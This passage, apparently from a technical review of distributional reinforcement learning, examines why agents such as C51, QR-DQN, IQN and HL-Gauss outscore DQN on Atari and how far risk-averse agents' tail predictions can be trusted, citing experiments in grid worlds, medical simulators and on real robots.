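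An agent that learns from one sample at a time using squared errors can lose the spread of returns from its predictions. Suppose the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each sample gives a target of exactly 0 or exactly 1, and 0.5 has the smallest average squared distance from these targets. Every stored value therefore moves to 0.5, and the prediction no longer shows any risk. The agent's average score and the accuracy of its predicted mean would not reveal the problem.

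All three papers propose new methods and use the comparisons to show that the alternatives are worse. They also judge the fit of the whole distribution, which is a weak test of the lowest 1%. But the error they describe, a collapsed distribution, is more serious for safety than a false alarm because it gives no warning at all. A false alarm makes an agent needlessly cautious or sends an engineer to inspect a harmless state.

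### Environments with real risk

None of these studies audited a deep agent's risk predictions where severe outcomes are real, rare and many steps away. The MinAtar results give a rough idea of whether such a risk would stand out from false alarms. If two actions have the same mean and one has a probability p of losing L relative to the other, the excess is about 2pL. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 20 therefore gives an excess of 0.04. In Breakout, the average predicted excess in QR-DQN's top 2% was about 0.18, nearly all of it false. Even if the network learned the rare loss perfectly, the state would rank well below the false alarms. A one-in-a-hundred chance of the same loss gives 0.4 and would stand out.

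These agents may thus be able to learn frequent, large risks, and the control corridor supports this for gambles that pay out at once. A harder control would delay each payoff by 20 or 50 steps and make the bad outcome rare. The true distributions would still be known, so a failure could only come from learning. Prasad says the main missing experiment is an audit of full Atari agents trained with the same randomness used to test them. That would be more realistic, but if the games again contained few real trade-offs, it would again mostly count false alarms.

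## Benchmark experiments: why distributional agents score higher

C51, QR-DQN and IQN became popular because of their scores on Atari games. In their standard form, all three choose the action with the highest predicted mean return, as DQN does, yet they scored far higher. If accurate return distributions caused the improvement, a high score would be indirect evidence that an agent's predicted tails can be trusted.

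The standard test was a set of 57 games, with each score expressed as a percentage of a human player's. Dabney and colleagues gave these figures in the 2018 paper on IQN, using each agent's best score in each game:

| Agent | Mean | Median | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 1 |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 434% | 124% | 1 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 1 |
| QR-DQN | 864% | 193% | 3 |
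| IQN | 1,019% | 218% | 5 |
| Rainbow | 1,189% | 230% | 2 |

With prioritised replay, an agent trains more often on past transitions that it predicted badly. Rainbow combines C51 with prioritised replay and several other improvements. Later agents have passed all these scores.

A single game can shift the mean considerably. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1,010% for C51 and later corrected it to 701%, because test episodes in Atlantis had exceeded the usual 30-minute limit. With the limit, C51's score on Atlantis fell from 22,824% to 5,199%, which accounts for the whole correction. The median stayed at 178%. But C51's lead over DQN did not depend on Atlantis. After a quarter of the training, C51 had beaten a fully trained DQN in 45 of the 57 games, and it kept a lead when a random quarter of the agent's choices had no effect.

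A distributional agent that acts on the mean has no preference between a sure 1 and the earlier gamble B, which has a 1% chance of −98, so predicting the −98 correctly can't help it choose between them. The agent must score higher because it estimates the mean more accurately or learns it sooner.

### Cautious and risk-seeking versions of IQN

Dabney and colleagues also tested whether the agent's risk preference affects its score. They trained IQN on six games and varied only how the agent weights its predicted quantiles when it compares actions, both in play and in the training target. One version used the 10% CVaR, which ignores high quantiles, and a milder risk-averse version gave them little weight. A third favoured high quantiles, and a fourth used weights fitted to human choices between gambles.

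In Asterix and Assault, both risk-averse versions scored much higher than the standard agent. But the 10% CVaR version scored lower than the standard agent in Q*bert and Space Invaders, and the risk-seeking version scored well below it in three of the six games. The version with human-like weights scored about the same as the standard agent.

These scores are averages over episodes, so the test didn't measure how bad the worst episodes were. The cautious agent's higher average score is also strange, because no agent can have a higher mean return than one that maximises it. Either the standard agent had not learned to maximise its mean return, or the discounted return it trained on was a poor guide to the score. Dabney and colleagues didn't settle the cause, but suggested that caution may keep the agent alive longer, which earns more points in many games. The benefit doesn't seem to be robust.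 In Lim and Malik's experiment on Asterix, which used the 25% CVaR, an agent using the same rule had a lower mean than a risk-neutral agent.

### Why a distributional agent can match an ordinary one exactly

*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) compares an agent that learns only means with one that learns distributions, both trained on the same experience. It proves that if each state and action has its own table entry and the distributional agent uses C51's projection, the two agents' estimated means are equal after every update.

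The projection is the only step that could make them differ. Suppose a shifted value y falls between the grid points z and z + d. C51 gives z a share (z + d − y)/d of the probability and gives z + d the remaining (y − z)/d. The mean of the two is

[z(z + d − y) + (z + d)(y − z)] / d = y

so the split leaves the mean unchanged. The same is true of a whole distribution, which is a weighted mixture of such values, as long as none of them falls outside the grid.

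For example, suppose the grid consists of whole numbers and the discount factor is 0.9. The distributional agent currently predicts a return of 2 or 4 with equal odds, and the ordinary agent predicts 3. Both receive a reward of 1 and reach a state where the distributional agent predicts 4 or 6 with equal odds and the ordinary agent predicts 5.

| | Distributional agent | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
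| Target before projection | 4.6 or 6.4, equal odds | 5.5 |
| Target after projection | 4, 5, 6 or 7 with odds of 20%, 30%, 30%, 20% | 5.5 |
| Mean of target | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Mean after moving a tenth of the way | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 3.25 | 3.25 |

The distributional agent moves a tenth of the way to the target by keeping 90% of its old distribution and mixing in 10% of the target distribution.

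If the means agree before an update, they agree after it. Both agents then rank the actions in the same order, so with the same random numbers for exploration they take the same actions and see the same rewards. By induction, they play identically forever. Lyle and colleagues confirmed this on a 12-by-12 grid, where the distributional agent performed identically to ordinary Q-learning.

The two agents' estimated means agree on every run, so in this setting C51's type of update can't raise scores by making those estimates less noisy or by helping the agent identify the best action.

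The equivalence extends to some agents that share information between states. A linear agent describes each state by a list of numbers, called features, and predicts the return as a weighted sum of them. A distributional agent can use weighted sums of the same features to predict cumulative probabilities, which are the probabilities of a return at or below each grid point. Lyle and colleagues proved that the means still agree if this agent updates its predictions in the corresponding way and starts with predictions that add up to one. The proof doesn't cover QR-DQN, whose projection can change the mean.

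### Where the two agents part

The proof also doesn't cover C51 as used in practice, even in the tabular case. C51's network outputs one logit for each grid point and converts the logits into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Training with cross-entropy then changes each logit by a small step size η times the target probability minus the predicted one.

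Under this rule, the change in the mean depends on the shape of the prediction. For example, suppose the grid is −1, 0 and 1, and the target is 1 with certainty. One prediction gives each value a probability of one third, and another gives 0 a probability of 80% and the others 10% each. Both have mean 0, so an ordinary agent would treat them alike. But for small η, the mean of the first rises by about η/3 and the mean of the second by only about η/10. The spread therefore affects how quickly the agent changes its estimate of the mean, even though the agent ignores the spread when it picks an action.

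A neural network adds a further difference because it also learns its features. Each output error changes the earlier layers, which changes the predictions for other states. Lyle and colleagues proved that with a nonlinear predictor, two agents that start with equal means can have different means after a single update.

A distributional agent can behave differently from an ordinary one without performing better. Lyle and colleagues tested this on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part pendulum. With fixed features, the ordinary agent learned faster than the distributional ones. It could do both tasks with a reduced set of features (80 for the pole), while the distributional agents performed poorly when they had too few. In *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation*, Bellemare, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) also found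 evidence that a distributional method with linear features may do worse than learning the mean directly.

When Lyle and colleagues replaced the fixed features with a two-layer network, C51 generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached the same score. A third agent also learned distributions, but without the softmax and with a squared-error type of loss on the cumulative probabilities. It learned less well than C51, and much less well on the pendulum, so learning a return distribution was not enough to produce the gain. Lyle and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from better learning in the network's early layers and from C51's softmax, though two small tasks are limited evidence.

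### Keeping the loss and dropping the return distribution

C51 differs from DQN in its output layer, its loss and its training target. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, separated these by training networks that keep C51's output layer and cross-entropy loss but never learn a return distribution. Their main method, HL-Gauss, builds its targets as follows:

1. Compute DQN's ordinary target, the reward plus γ times the highest predicted mean at the next state. This is a single number, y.
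2. Centre a normal distribution on y, with a fixed standard deviation of usually 0.75 times the width of a bin.
3. Give each bin the share of this bell curve that lies within it.
4. Train the network's probabilities towards these shares with cross-entropy, and use the mean of the predicted distribution to choose actions.

With bins centred on whole numbers and y = 2.3, the target assigns 1% of the probability to 0, 13% to 1, 46% to 2, 34% to 3, 5% to 4 and the small remainder to 5, which keeps its mean at 2.3.

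The designer, not the environment, sets the spread of this target. In the opening example, an action gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state is either one with a certain return of 10 or one whose return is a coin flip between 0 and 20. C51 would learn outcomes of 1, 10 and 19. HL-Gauss estimates a mean of 10 for both next states, so its target is always the same narrow bell curve around 10.

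HL-Gauss retains randomness only from the next step. If the bins reach far enough, the prediction for gamble B has a small peak near −98, because about one observed reward in a hundred is −98. But in a state that leads to B, the target contains only B's mean, so the peak disappears. In states where neither the next reward nor the next state is random, the predicted spread is always the same. With 51 bins from −10 to 10, the 5% CVaR in these states is about 0.6 below the mean, whether disaster later in the episode is likely or impossible.

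Farebrother and colleagues compared the methods on 60 Atari games, with five training runs of 200 million frames per game. They added randomness by having the games repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time.

| Method | Return distribution in the target? | Loss | Score compared with DQN trained on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax output, scalar target | No | Squared error | No gain |
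| Two-Hot: scalar target split between two neighbouring bins | No | Cross-entropy | Lower |
| C51 | Yes | Cross-entropy | Higher |
| HL-Gauss | No | Cross-entropy | Highest |

Farebrother and colleagues tested the softmax with squared error in a separate experiment. HL-Gauss beat squared error in about three-quarters of the games, and by at least 10% in half of them. It also beat C51 when the agents learned from a fixed set of recorded play on 17 games. In another experiment, a single network learned 40 games from recorded play. The largest HL-Gauss network scored about 45% higher than the best earlier result, and HL-Gauss improved more with network size than C51 did, but they could do only one training run per setting.

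HL-Gauss also outperformed squared error beyond the standard Atari test. It scored about 30% higher on 20 Atari games with a larger type of network, 40% higher on the word game Wordle, and 67% higher at its peak on simulated robot grasping. Farebrother and colleagues also report a 70% improvement in chess, but that result has little bearing on C51 because the baseline was another classification method and the network learned from a chess engine's evaluations without bootstrapping.

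The comparison with HL-Gauss shows that an agent can beat DQN by more than C51 does without learning a return distribution. Bellemare and colleagues had found a hint of this in their 2017 paper on C51, when they tested a version with only two possible returns, −10 and 10, trained on a scalar target. With two returns, one probability determines the whole prediction, so the network predicts only the mean. This version still beat DQN in three of five games, though C51 with 51 values did better.

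Replacing the scalar target with a return distribution did help C51. Two-Hot and C51 had the same settings and differed only in whether the target was a scalar or a distribution, but C51 scored higher than DQN and Two-Hot scored lower. Farebrother and colleagues attribute this to Two-Hot not spreading enough probability to neighbouring bins, which C51 does as a side effect of modelling the return. To test this, they tried five widths of the bell curve and four numbers of bins on 13 games. A wide range of widths beat Two-Hot, and the best width did not seem to depend on the number of bins.

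A spread-out target therefore seems to help, even if its spread doesn't match the actual spread of returns. The comparison doesn't show whether matching it would improve on artificial smoothing, because no agent tested combined the two. A further experiment could give HL-Gauss a different width in each state, using widths matched to C51's predictions in one version and the same widths randomly shuffled between states in another. If both versions scored the same, the amount of spread would matter but not its accuracy.

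Another result casts doubt on the original Atari comparison. When Farebrother and colleagues switched off the repeated actions, which made the games deterministic, HL-Gauss and squared error scored about the same, and both scored higher than C51. (One caption in the paper states that HL-Gauss beats squared error only in deterministic games, which contradicts the text and the main results.) Yet C51 had outscored DQN in 2017, also in deterministic games. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN with Adam, an optimiser that earlier research found to narrow the gap between DQN and distributional agents, so part of the 2017 gap may have come from how people trained DQN at the time.

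### Better features or an easier loss

In 2017, Bellemare and colleagues suggested several possible reasons why distributional agents score higher. One was that a network learns more about the game by predicting the probability of each possible return than by predicting a single number. Researchers call such extra predictions auxiliary tasks. The agent doesn't need them to act, but the layers that produce them also produce the mean.

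Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, developed a theory of how extra predictions change a network's features during training, and tested which predictions help when rewards are sparse. These included random cumulants, which are arbitrary signals whose future sums the network learns to predict. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) takes the same approach, focusing on random cumulants and on groups of predictors for the same return. For several such tasks, the features provably converge to directions that depend on the environment's transitions between states.

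This makes it plausible that extra predictions improve features, but it isn't direct evidence about return distributions. A random signal varies from state to state even if the agent has never received a reward. In that case the return is always 0, so predicting its quantiles teaches the network no more than predicting its mean.

Dabney and colleagues tested the idea with IQN. They expected an agent with one quantile level per update to do about as well as DQN, because it would make no extra predictions. More levels sped up early learning considerably. But with a single level for the prediction and one for the target, IQN still reached about three times DQN's score on six games by the end of training. This weakens the simple version of the idea, in which the number of predictions per update matters. A weaker version could still hold, because the level is drawn afresh each time, so the network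 still has to learn the whole range of quantiles over many updates.

Farebrother and colleagues measured feature quality more directly. They took networks trained on Atari, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer from scratch. Features from networks trained with cross-entropy supported better play than those from networks trained with squared error. HL-Gauss had the best features, so better features don't require a return distribution. The test doesn't show that better features cause the higher scores, because each network had learned from its own play. A network that plays well reaches more of the game, and this experience could improve its features.

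Other experiments suggest that the loss contributes to the higher scores. When a softmax is trained with cross-entropy, the correction to each raw output stays between −1 and 1, however far the prediction is from the target. With squared error, the correction grows with the gap. Bounded corrections can't fully explain the higher scores, though. Farebrother and colleagues note that a softmax already bounds the outputs and their gradients, but in their test it did not help an agent that kept the squared error.

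They found better support for two other advantages of cross-entropy. When they added random noise to the rewards in recorded play, scores fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. They also tested the effect of changing targets. An agent's targets change as it improves its policy, so they trained some agents only to evaluate the fixed policy behind the recorded data, and most of the advantage of HL-Gauss disappeared. In a separate test on images, they increased the size of the targets in five stages. The network trained with squared error became slower to fit each new set, but the networks trained with cross-entropy did not.

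### Steadier means from quantile learning

QR-DQN and IQN scored higher than C51 but use a quantile loss, so cross-entropy can't explain their scores. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for quantile methods. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Intrinsic Benefits of Categorical Distributional Loss* as more robust estimation in random environments.

Suppose an action pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 1. An ordinary agent with a step size of 0.1 raises its estimate by about 10 each time it receives the 100, and the estimate then decays. It fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 2.3, which can easily reverse the ranking of two actions. In QR-DQN's simplest learning rule, the size of the update doesn't depend on the size of the prediction error. With the same step size, a reward of 100 raises the average of the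 quantiles by at most 0.05.

With 200 quantiles, two should settle at 100 and the rest at 0, which gives the correct mean of 1. The agent therefore gets a steadier estimate by learning the distribution, and the learned quantiles help produce it. This is compatible with the equivalence result, which covers C51's projection but not quantiles.

However, the property that steadies the mean also slows learning in the tail, which is why the lowest quantile for gamble B could need over a million visits to reach its correct value. If this account is right, QR-DQN scores well partly because it reacts weakly to rare extremes. An error in any single quantile also has little effect on the mean, so a high score is weak evidence that the lowest quantile is accurate.

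### Exploration guided by uncertainty

Sun and colleagues propose that C51 benefits from the information in its distribution through better exploration. They split the target distribution p into a part that represents the mean and a remainder:

p = (1 − ε) × (all probability in the bin that contains the mean) + ε × μ

where μ is another distribution and ε is large enough to keep all its probabilities from becoming negative. The cross-entropy loss splits in the same way. Apart from a constant factor, it is

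−log q(bin that contains the mean) + ε/(1 − ε) × cross-entropy(μ, q)

where q is the network's prediction. Sun and colleagues prove that as the bins become narrower, minimising the term on the left amounts to learning the mean as DQN does. They conclude that the difference between C51 and DQN comes from the remaining term, which pushes the prediction to match the rest of the distribution.

The argument that this term encourages exploration is weaker. The paper studies this effect in a modified agent that receives an extra reward for visiting states where its predicted distribution is far from the target, which gives it a reason to seek out states whose uncertainty it has misjudged. C51 receives no such reward. It picks its actions by the mean and reduces the mismatch in the states it happens to visit.

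To test their account, Sun and colleagues trained C51 on eight Atari games, with three runs per game, using μ as the target instead of p. As they lowered ε, performance in most games fell from roughly C51's level to DQN's. They take this as evidence that information beyond the mean is essential.

But the change also affects the mean. Suppose the target assigns probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% to the values 1, 2 and 3. Its mean is 1.8, which lies in the bin around 2. With ε = 0.5, μ has probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and its mean is 1.6. Lower values of ε increase this error, and bootstrapping passes it on to earlier states. Some of the loss in performance could therefore come from errors in the mean.

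Two results from Farebrother and colleagues also count against exploration as the main cause. C51 beat squared error on recorded play, where the agent doesn't explore. HL-Gauss also beat C51, even though HL-Gauss's targets contain almost no information about the environment's uncertainty. Exploration could still help in some tasks. When Sun and colleagues combined a distributional agent with a bonus for varied actions on simulated robots, the combination beat either method alone in some tasks, such as getting a humanoid to stand up, and did worse in others.

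Sun and colleagues mention theoretical work showing a statistical benefit from learning distributions, especially where the best achievable cost is small. Those proofs concern other algorithms, so they don't explain the Atari scores of C51 or QR-DQN.

### A smoother objective in chaotic systems

In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) offer a more recent explanation for chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. They argue that distributional agents have smoother training objectives in these systems.

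They compare two bounds on how much the return can change between nearby states. Suppose that each step can multiply the distance between two trajectories by K, and that rewards change by at most one unit per unit of distance. The difference between the returns of two single runs of T steps is then at most

1 + γK + (γK)² + … + (γK)ᵀ⁻¹

times the initial distance. With γ = 0.9, K = 1.5 and 20 steps, this is about 1,150. For return distributions, they use a different number, L, which limits how far apart the *distributions* of the next state can be, in Wasserstein-1 distance. If γL is below 1, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two return distributions is at most 1/(1 − γL) times the initial distance. With L = 1, this is 10.

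This difference is large, but it is between single runs and distributions. The gap between two means cannot exceed the Wasserstein-1 distance between their distributions, so the true means are at least as smooth as the distributions, and the bound of 10 applies to them too. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the advantage to how easily a network can minimise the loss, which the theorem doesn't cover. The bound also gives no advantage in a fully observed deterministic system, where L equals K.

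The experiments compared QR-DQN, DQN and PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly and does not learn return distributions. Each method ran six times on four tasks. In two tasks, the agent stabilises a chaotic equation, and QR-DQN's gains over DQN were small or inconsistent. In the other two, a weak swimmer has to use chaotic currents to reach a goal, and QR-DQN had a clearer advantage. QR-DQN's errors also varied less from state to state than DQN's. But PPO learned in about a fifth of the time on all four tasks and had the highest final return on three.

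These results fit the idea that smoother training helps, and they weaken the case that an agent needs a return distribution to train smoothly. They don't distinguish between the explanations for QR-DQN's gain, because QR-DQN and DQN differ in the loss, the number of outputs and the target. Running HL-Gauss on the same four tasks would help distinguish them by testing a smoothed loss without a return distribution.

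### How much a high score says about the tail

Some researchers attribute the success of distributional agents to representation learning rather than risk control. They are right to rule out risk control for agents that choose actions by their mean return. If C51 replaced its prediction for gamble B with a guaranteed return of 1, it would make the same choice at that moment, so its score can't come from recognising that B can return −98.

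The positive half is less certain. The best evidence for it comes from cross-entropy agents, which have both good features and high scores, but the features may be partly a result of good play. Farebrother and colleagues did not test quantile agents. A comparable experiment would train QR-DQN's quantiles on DQN's scalar target plus artificial noise of a fixed width, keeping the loss and the number of outputs the same. If the score did not drop, the return distribution would be unnecessary for quantile agents too. If it dropped, the account based on steadier means would gain support.

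Even if the learned distribution itself helps agents score higher, it can do so with little accuracy in the far tail. Steadier estimates of the mean require quantiles that are about right on average, and exploration requires a rough idea of where the spread is large. An agent could meet either requirement while missing a one-in-a-thousand disaster. Consistent with this, agents with higher scores in Prasad's audit did no better at predicting differences in risk.

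## Trials of risk-averse agents: what they show and how much testing a tail claim needs

High game scores are weak evidence that an agent estimates the tail accurately. A better test is to run risk-averse agents where bad outcomes are possible and count how often they occur. Researchers have tried this in grid worlds, in medical simulators and on real robots. The agents usually became more careful, and several had fewer bad outcomes with little loss in average performance. It is harder to tell whether accurate tail estimates were the reason.

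### Small problems with a known safe choice

Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, built three 3-by-3 grids in which the route with the highest mean return differs from the safer one. Their agent learns the return distribution and takes the action that maximizes half the mean plus half the 10% quantile. The table compares its total reward with DQN's.

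| Grid | DQN: mean / 10% quantile | Risk-averse agent: mean / 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 0.300 / −1.246 | 0.100 / −0.126 |
| Random wind | 0.703 / 0.118 | 0.625 / 0.346 |
| Both | 0.347 / −1.030 | 0.333 / 0.018 |

In the third grid, the agent lowered its mean return by 0.014 and raised the 10% quantile by more than 1. When Théate and Ernst gave the quantile no weight, the same agent performed much like DQN, so the risk term caused the change in behaviour.

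The hazards were common, though. In the first grid, the risky goal pays about 1 with probability 75% and about −1 with probability 25%. If the chance of the loss were 5%, the 10% quantile would not reflect it, and the agent would prefer the risky goal. Théate and Ernst judged the accuracy of the learned distributions by eye.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, tested risk-averse planners that use tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state and records the results for each action tried. Ordinary tree-search planners keep only the average result. The new planners keep a distribution, either on a fixed grid or as a set of values that adapts to the samples, and choose actions by CVaR. They aim for dynamic CVaR, but the researchers scored them by static CVaR on new simulated episodes (rollouts) that the planner had not used in its search.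 Each task had 50 planning runs, with 200 rollouts per run. The table gives the CVaR of the return and the average number of catastrophes per 200 rollouts.

| Task and CVaR level | Ordinary planner (UCT) | Fixed grid | Adaptive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure, 25% | −10.0 / 119.8 | 2.0 / 0 | 2.0 / 0 |
| Road network, 5% | −31.7 / 2.8 | −31.4 / 3.4 | −28.2 / 0 |
| Cliff shortcut, 5% | −14.6 / 8.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
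| Betting, 25% | −16.0 / 21.1 | −5.6 / 2.0 | −13.7 / 8.5 |
| Guarded maze, 25% | −0.132 / 61.7 | −0.042 / 1.3 | −0.039 / 0 |

At least one of the new planners greatly reduced catastrophes in every task, but the results table omits mean returns, which can matter a great deal. In the treasure task, the risky branch pays 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, for a mean of 194. The safe branch pays 2. The risk-averse planners therefore gave up 192 on average to avoid a possible loss of 10. Taking the safe branch maximizes the 25% CVaR, but few people would want that choice.

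On the road network, the adaptive planner chose a safer route than the fixed-grid planner, even though its estimate of the best achievable value was off by 5.1 and the fixed-grid planner's by only 1.4. A planner can behave better with a worse estimate because the estimate averages over every action the search tried, including poor ones, while the choice only requires the best action to rank first.

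Trinh and colleagues also tuned the CVaR level for each task, whereas a designer would normally fix the acceptable risk in advance. Running the same planners at a level of 100%, where CVaR equals the mean, would show how much of the gain comes from risk aversion and how much from the new search method. The planners sample directly from a simulator, so their success is only indirect evidence about the tails that a deep network learns by bootstrapping.

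### Learning a cautious policy faster

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, asked how quickly an agent can learn to be cautious. Their agent stores distributions in C51's format and picks the action with the best 25% CVaR. To encourage exploration, it lowers the cumulative probability of every return below the maximum by c/√n, where c is a constant and n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. This moves probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible return, so rarely tried actions look attractive.

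In one test, the agent chose an insulin dose after each of five meals in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The researchers tuned the method on one simulated adult and tested it on three others, with ten training runs each. The table gives the share of episodes during learning in which the patient had dangerously high or low blood glucose.

| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
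|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Both agents maximised the same CVaR and differed only in how they explored, so the comparison shows that one learned faster than the other. Keramati and colleagues left out a risk-neutral agent because it would pursue a different objective. That is reasonable for a study of exploration, but it leaves open whether a risk-neutral agent would have harmed fewer patients. It might have done well, because the reward falls with the square of the distance from a target glucose level and so already penalises extremes heavily.

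The method also distorts the predicted tail by design. With c = 1 and 2,500 visits, the shift is 2%, enough to remove gamble B's 1% chance of −98 from the prediction. The shift falls to 1% only after 10,000 visits. These predictions are therefore unsuitable as safety warnings during training, and the researchers recommend the method for outcomes that are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

### Robots that grasp and walk

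Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) report the largest gains on real hardware in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*. They trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin, using 559,642 recorded episodes, and tested each policy on 210 real grasps. Their baseline, QT-Opt, learns only the mean, while the other policies in the table use a version of IQN. The "Wang" settings shift the quantile levels the agent averages over, and in the cautious setting half of those levels lie below 23%.

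| Policy | Successful grasps |
|---|---|
| QT-Opt, mean only | 70.0% |
| IQN version, risk-neutral | 82.0% |
| IQN version, 40% CVaR | 85.2% |
| IQN version, cautious Wang setting | 87.6% |
| IQN version, risk-seeking Wang setting | 78.1% |

About two-thirds of the improvement over QT-Opt came from learning a distribution while still choosing actions by the mean. Choosing cautiously added 5.6 points, or 12 grasps out of 210. This is about 1.6 standard errors, and the cautious Wang setting was the best of several the researchers tried.

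The robots sometimes broke gripper fingers by pressing too hard. Three risk-averse policies broke a total of one finger in 630 grasps. Three risk-neutral policies broke eight, four of them under QT-Opt, and the risk-seeking policy broke four in only 210 grasps. Bodnar and colleagues take this as a good sign of safer control but acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical significance. The fairest comparison leaves out QT-Opt, leaving one broken finger in 630 grasps for the risk-averse policies and four in 420 for the risk-neutral ones. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the risk-averse policies would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

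Even a much larger sample would not show that the agents had predicted the damage. The reward is 1 for a successful grasp, less 0.01 for each time step, so a broken finger lowers the return no more than a failed grasp does, and the learned distribution has no separate tail for breakage. The cautious policies repositioned the gripper and sometimes dropped a badly held object to try again, which probably protected the fingers as a side effect. But with awkward paper sleeves, this caution often led the robots to keep searching for a better position and never attempt a grasp.

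Caution also raised the average success rate of grasps, just as it raised IQN's average score in some Atari games. This may be because a network trained on recorded data overestimates the value of actions that are rare in that data, and choosing by low quantiles offsets the error.

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot whose operator can adjust how much risk it takes while it walks. A network predicts quantiles of the return, as in QR-DQN, and the training algorithm, a version of PPO, scores actions by a weighted average of those quantiles. The researchers then commanded the real robot to walk up steps of two heights. "Failed" means that the robot tried to climb the step but did not get up it.

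| Setting | 27 cm: refused / failed / succeeded | 41 cm: refused / failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

(The paper's text assigns seven tries to the lower step and eight to the higher one, but its percentages fit only the reverse.)

Refusing the 41 cm step was the right decision, since the robot could not climb it at any setting. On the 27 cm step, the risk-seeking robot had the fewest failures and the most successes, so caution did not help there. With seven or eight tries per cell, these results show that the setting changes behaviour but give only a rough idea of the risk.

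In simulations from the same paper, Schneider and colleagues also made a comparison that the other trials lack, training agents without return distributions and making them cautious through the reward instead. One version scaled the reward for following the commanded speed, so that at low settings staying upright counted for relatively more. These agents also fell less and followed commands less closely as the operator asked for more caution, which shows that a robot can learn adjustable caution without a return distribution. But the distributional agent earned a clearly higher return than either reward-shaped version, and the version with the scaled speed reward stopped walking at its most cautious setting.

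This is good evidence for the practical value of distributional methods, because tuning rewards for a walking robot takes a lot of time and resources. However, it comes from one training run per method in a deterministic simulation, so luck in training could explain part of the gap. The researchers did not check how well the predicted distributions match the true ones, leaving that to future work.

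### Telling accurate tails from general caution

An agent can avoid accidents by slowing down everywhere. That may be useful, but it doesn't justify trusting the agent's prediction that a particular action is safe.

The most direct check is to compare the CVaR the agent predicts at the start of an episode with the CVaR of fresh rollouts under the same policy. If the agent predicts −18 and the rollouts give −60, it may still be safer than the other agents, but its prediction is useless as a risk estimate. None of these five papers bases its conclusions on this comparison. Restarting from individual states, as in Prasad's audit, extends the check to single decisions.

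A second control is a risk-neutral agent with an explicit penalty for the bad outcome. The experimenter should try a range of penalties, because a single badly chosen one would make the distributional agent look better than it is. Plotting the mean against the tail for each penalty then shows whether the penalised agents reach the same combinations as the distributional agent. If they do, learning the distribution was convenient but not necessary for the safety.

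A third test is to move the hazard and retrain the agent. Suppose a grid has two shortcuts, one of them dangerous, and the experimenter swaps which one is dangerous. After retraining, an agent with accurate tail estimates should switch to the shortcut that is now safe, while a generally cautious agent would avoid both shortcuts in either version.

### Learning from whole episodes

An agent can also become risk-averse without predicting a tail at all. A CVaR policy gradient works from complete episodes:

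1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the total return of each.
2. Estimate the α-quantile q from these returns.
3. For each episode with a return R below q, make the actions taken in it less likely, in proportion to q − R.
4. Repeat with the changed policy.

The method measures returns directly, so it avoids bootstrapping errors. It also targets static CVaR directly, although a policy that uses only the current state may still do worse than the best policy with memory.

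The plain method needs a lot of data because it learns only from the worst episodes. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) used 20 episodes per update. At the 10% level, the plain method learns from the two worst and discards the other 18, so it never learns from its successes. It can also stop learning entirely. If the two worst episodes both run out of time with the same return R, the estimated quantile q equals that return, q − R is zero for both, and the policy does not change.

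Their remedy brings back a learned return distribution in a supporting role. They write the objective as a weighted sum of two equivalent expressions for CVaR:

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × average quantile below level α

They estimate the CVaR term from whole episodes. For the quantile term, a network learns quantiles by bootstrapping, and an action gets credit when the reward plus the next state's predicted return exceeds the current quantile. Every episode contributes to this term. If ω shrinks to zero during training, errors in the learned quantiles can affect learning but not the final objective.

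The researchers compared methods over ten training runs on three tasks. The first was a maze, with CVaR measured at the 10% level, where the short route crosses a square whose random reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30. The plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the combined method quickly settled on the longer, safe route. The second was a moon-landing task at the 20% level, where landing on the right half added noise with a standard deviation of 100. Only the combined method landed on the left nearly every time, and it had the highest CVaR. In the third task, balancing a pendulum, it achieved a high average return while remaining cautious.

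The hazard in all three tasks is noise that the agent meets whenever it enters the wrong region, so a few visits reveal it. But if a disaster happened once in a thousand episodes, 98% of 20-episode batches would not include one.

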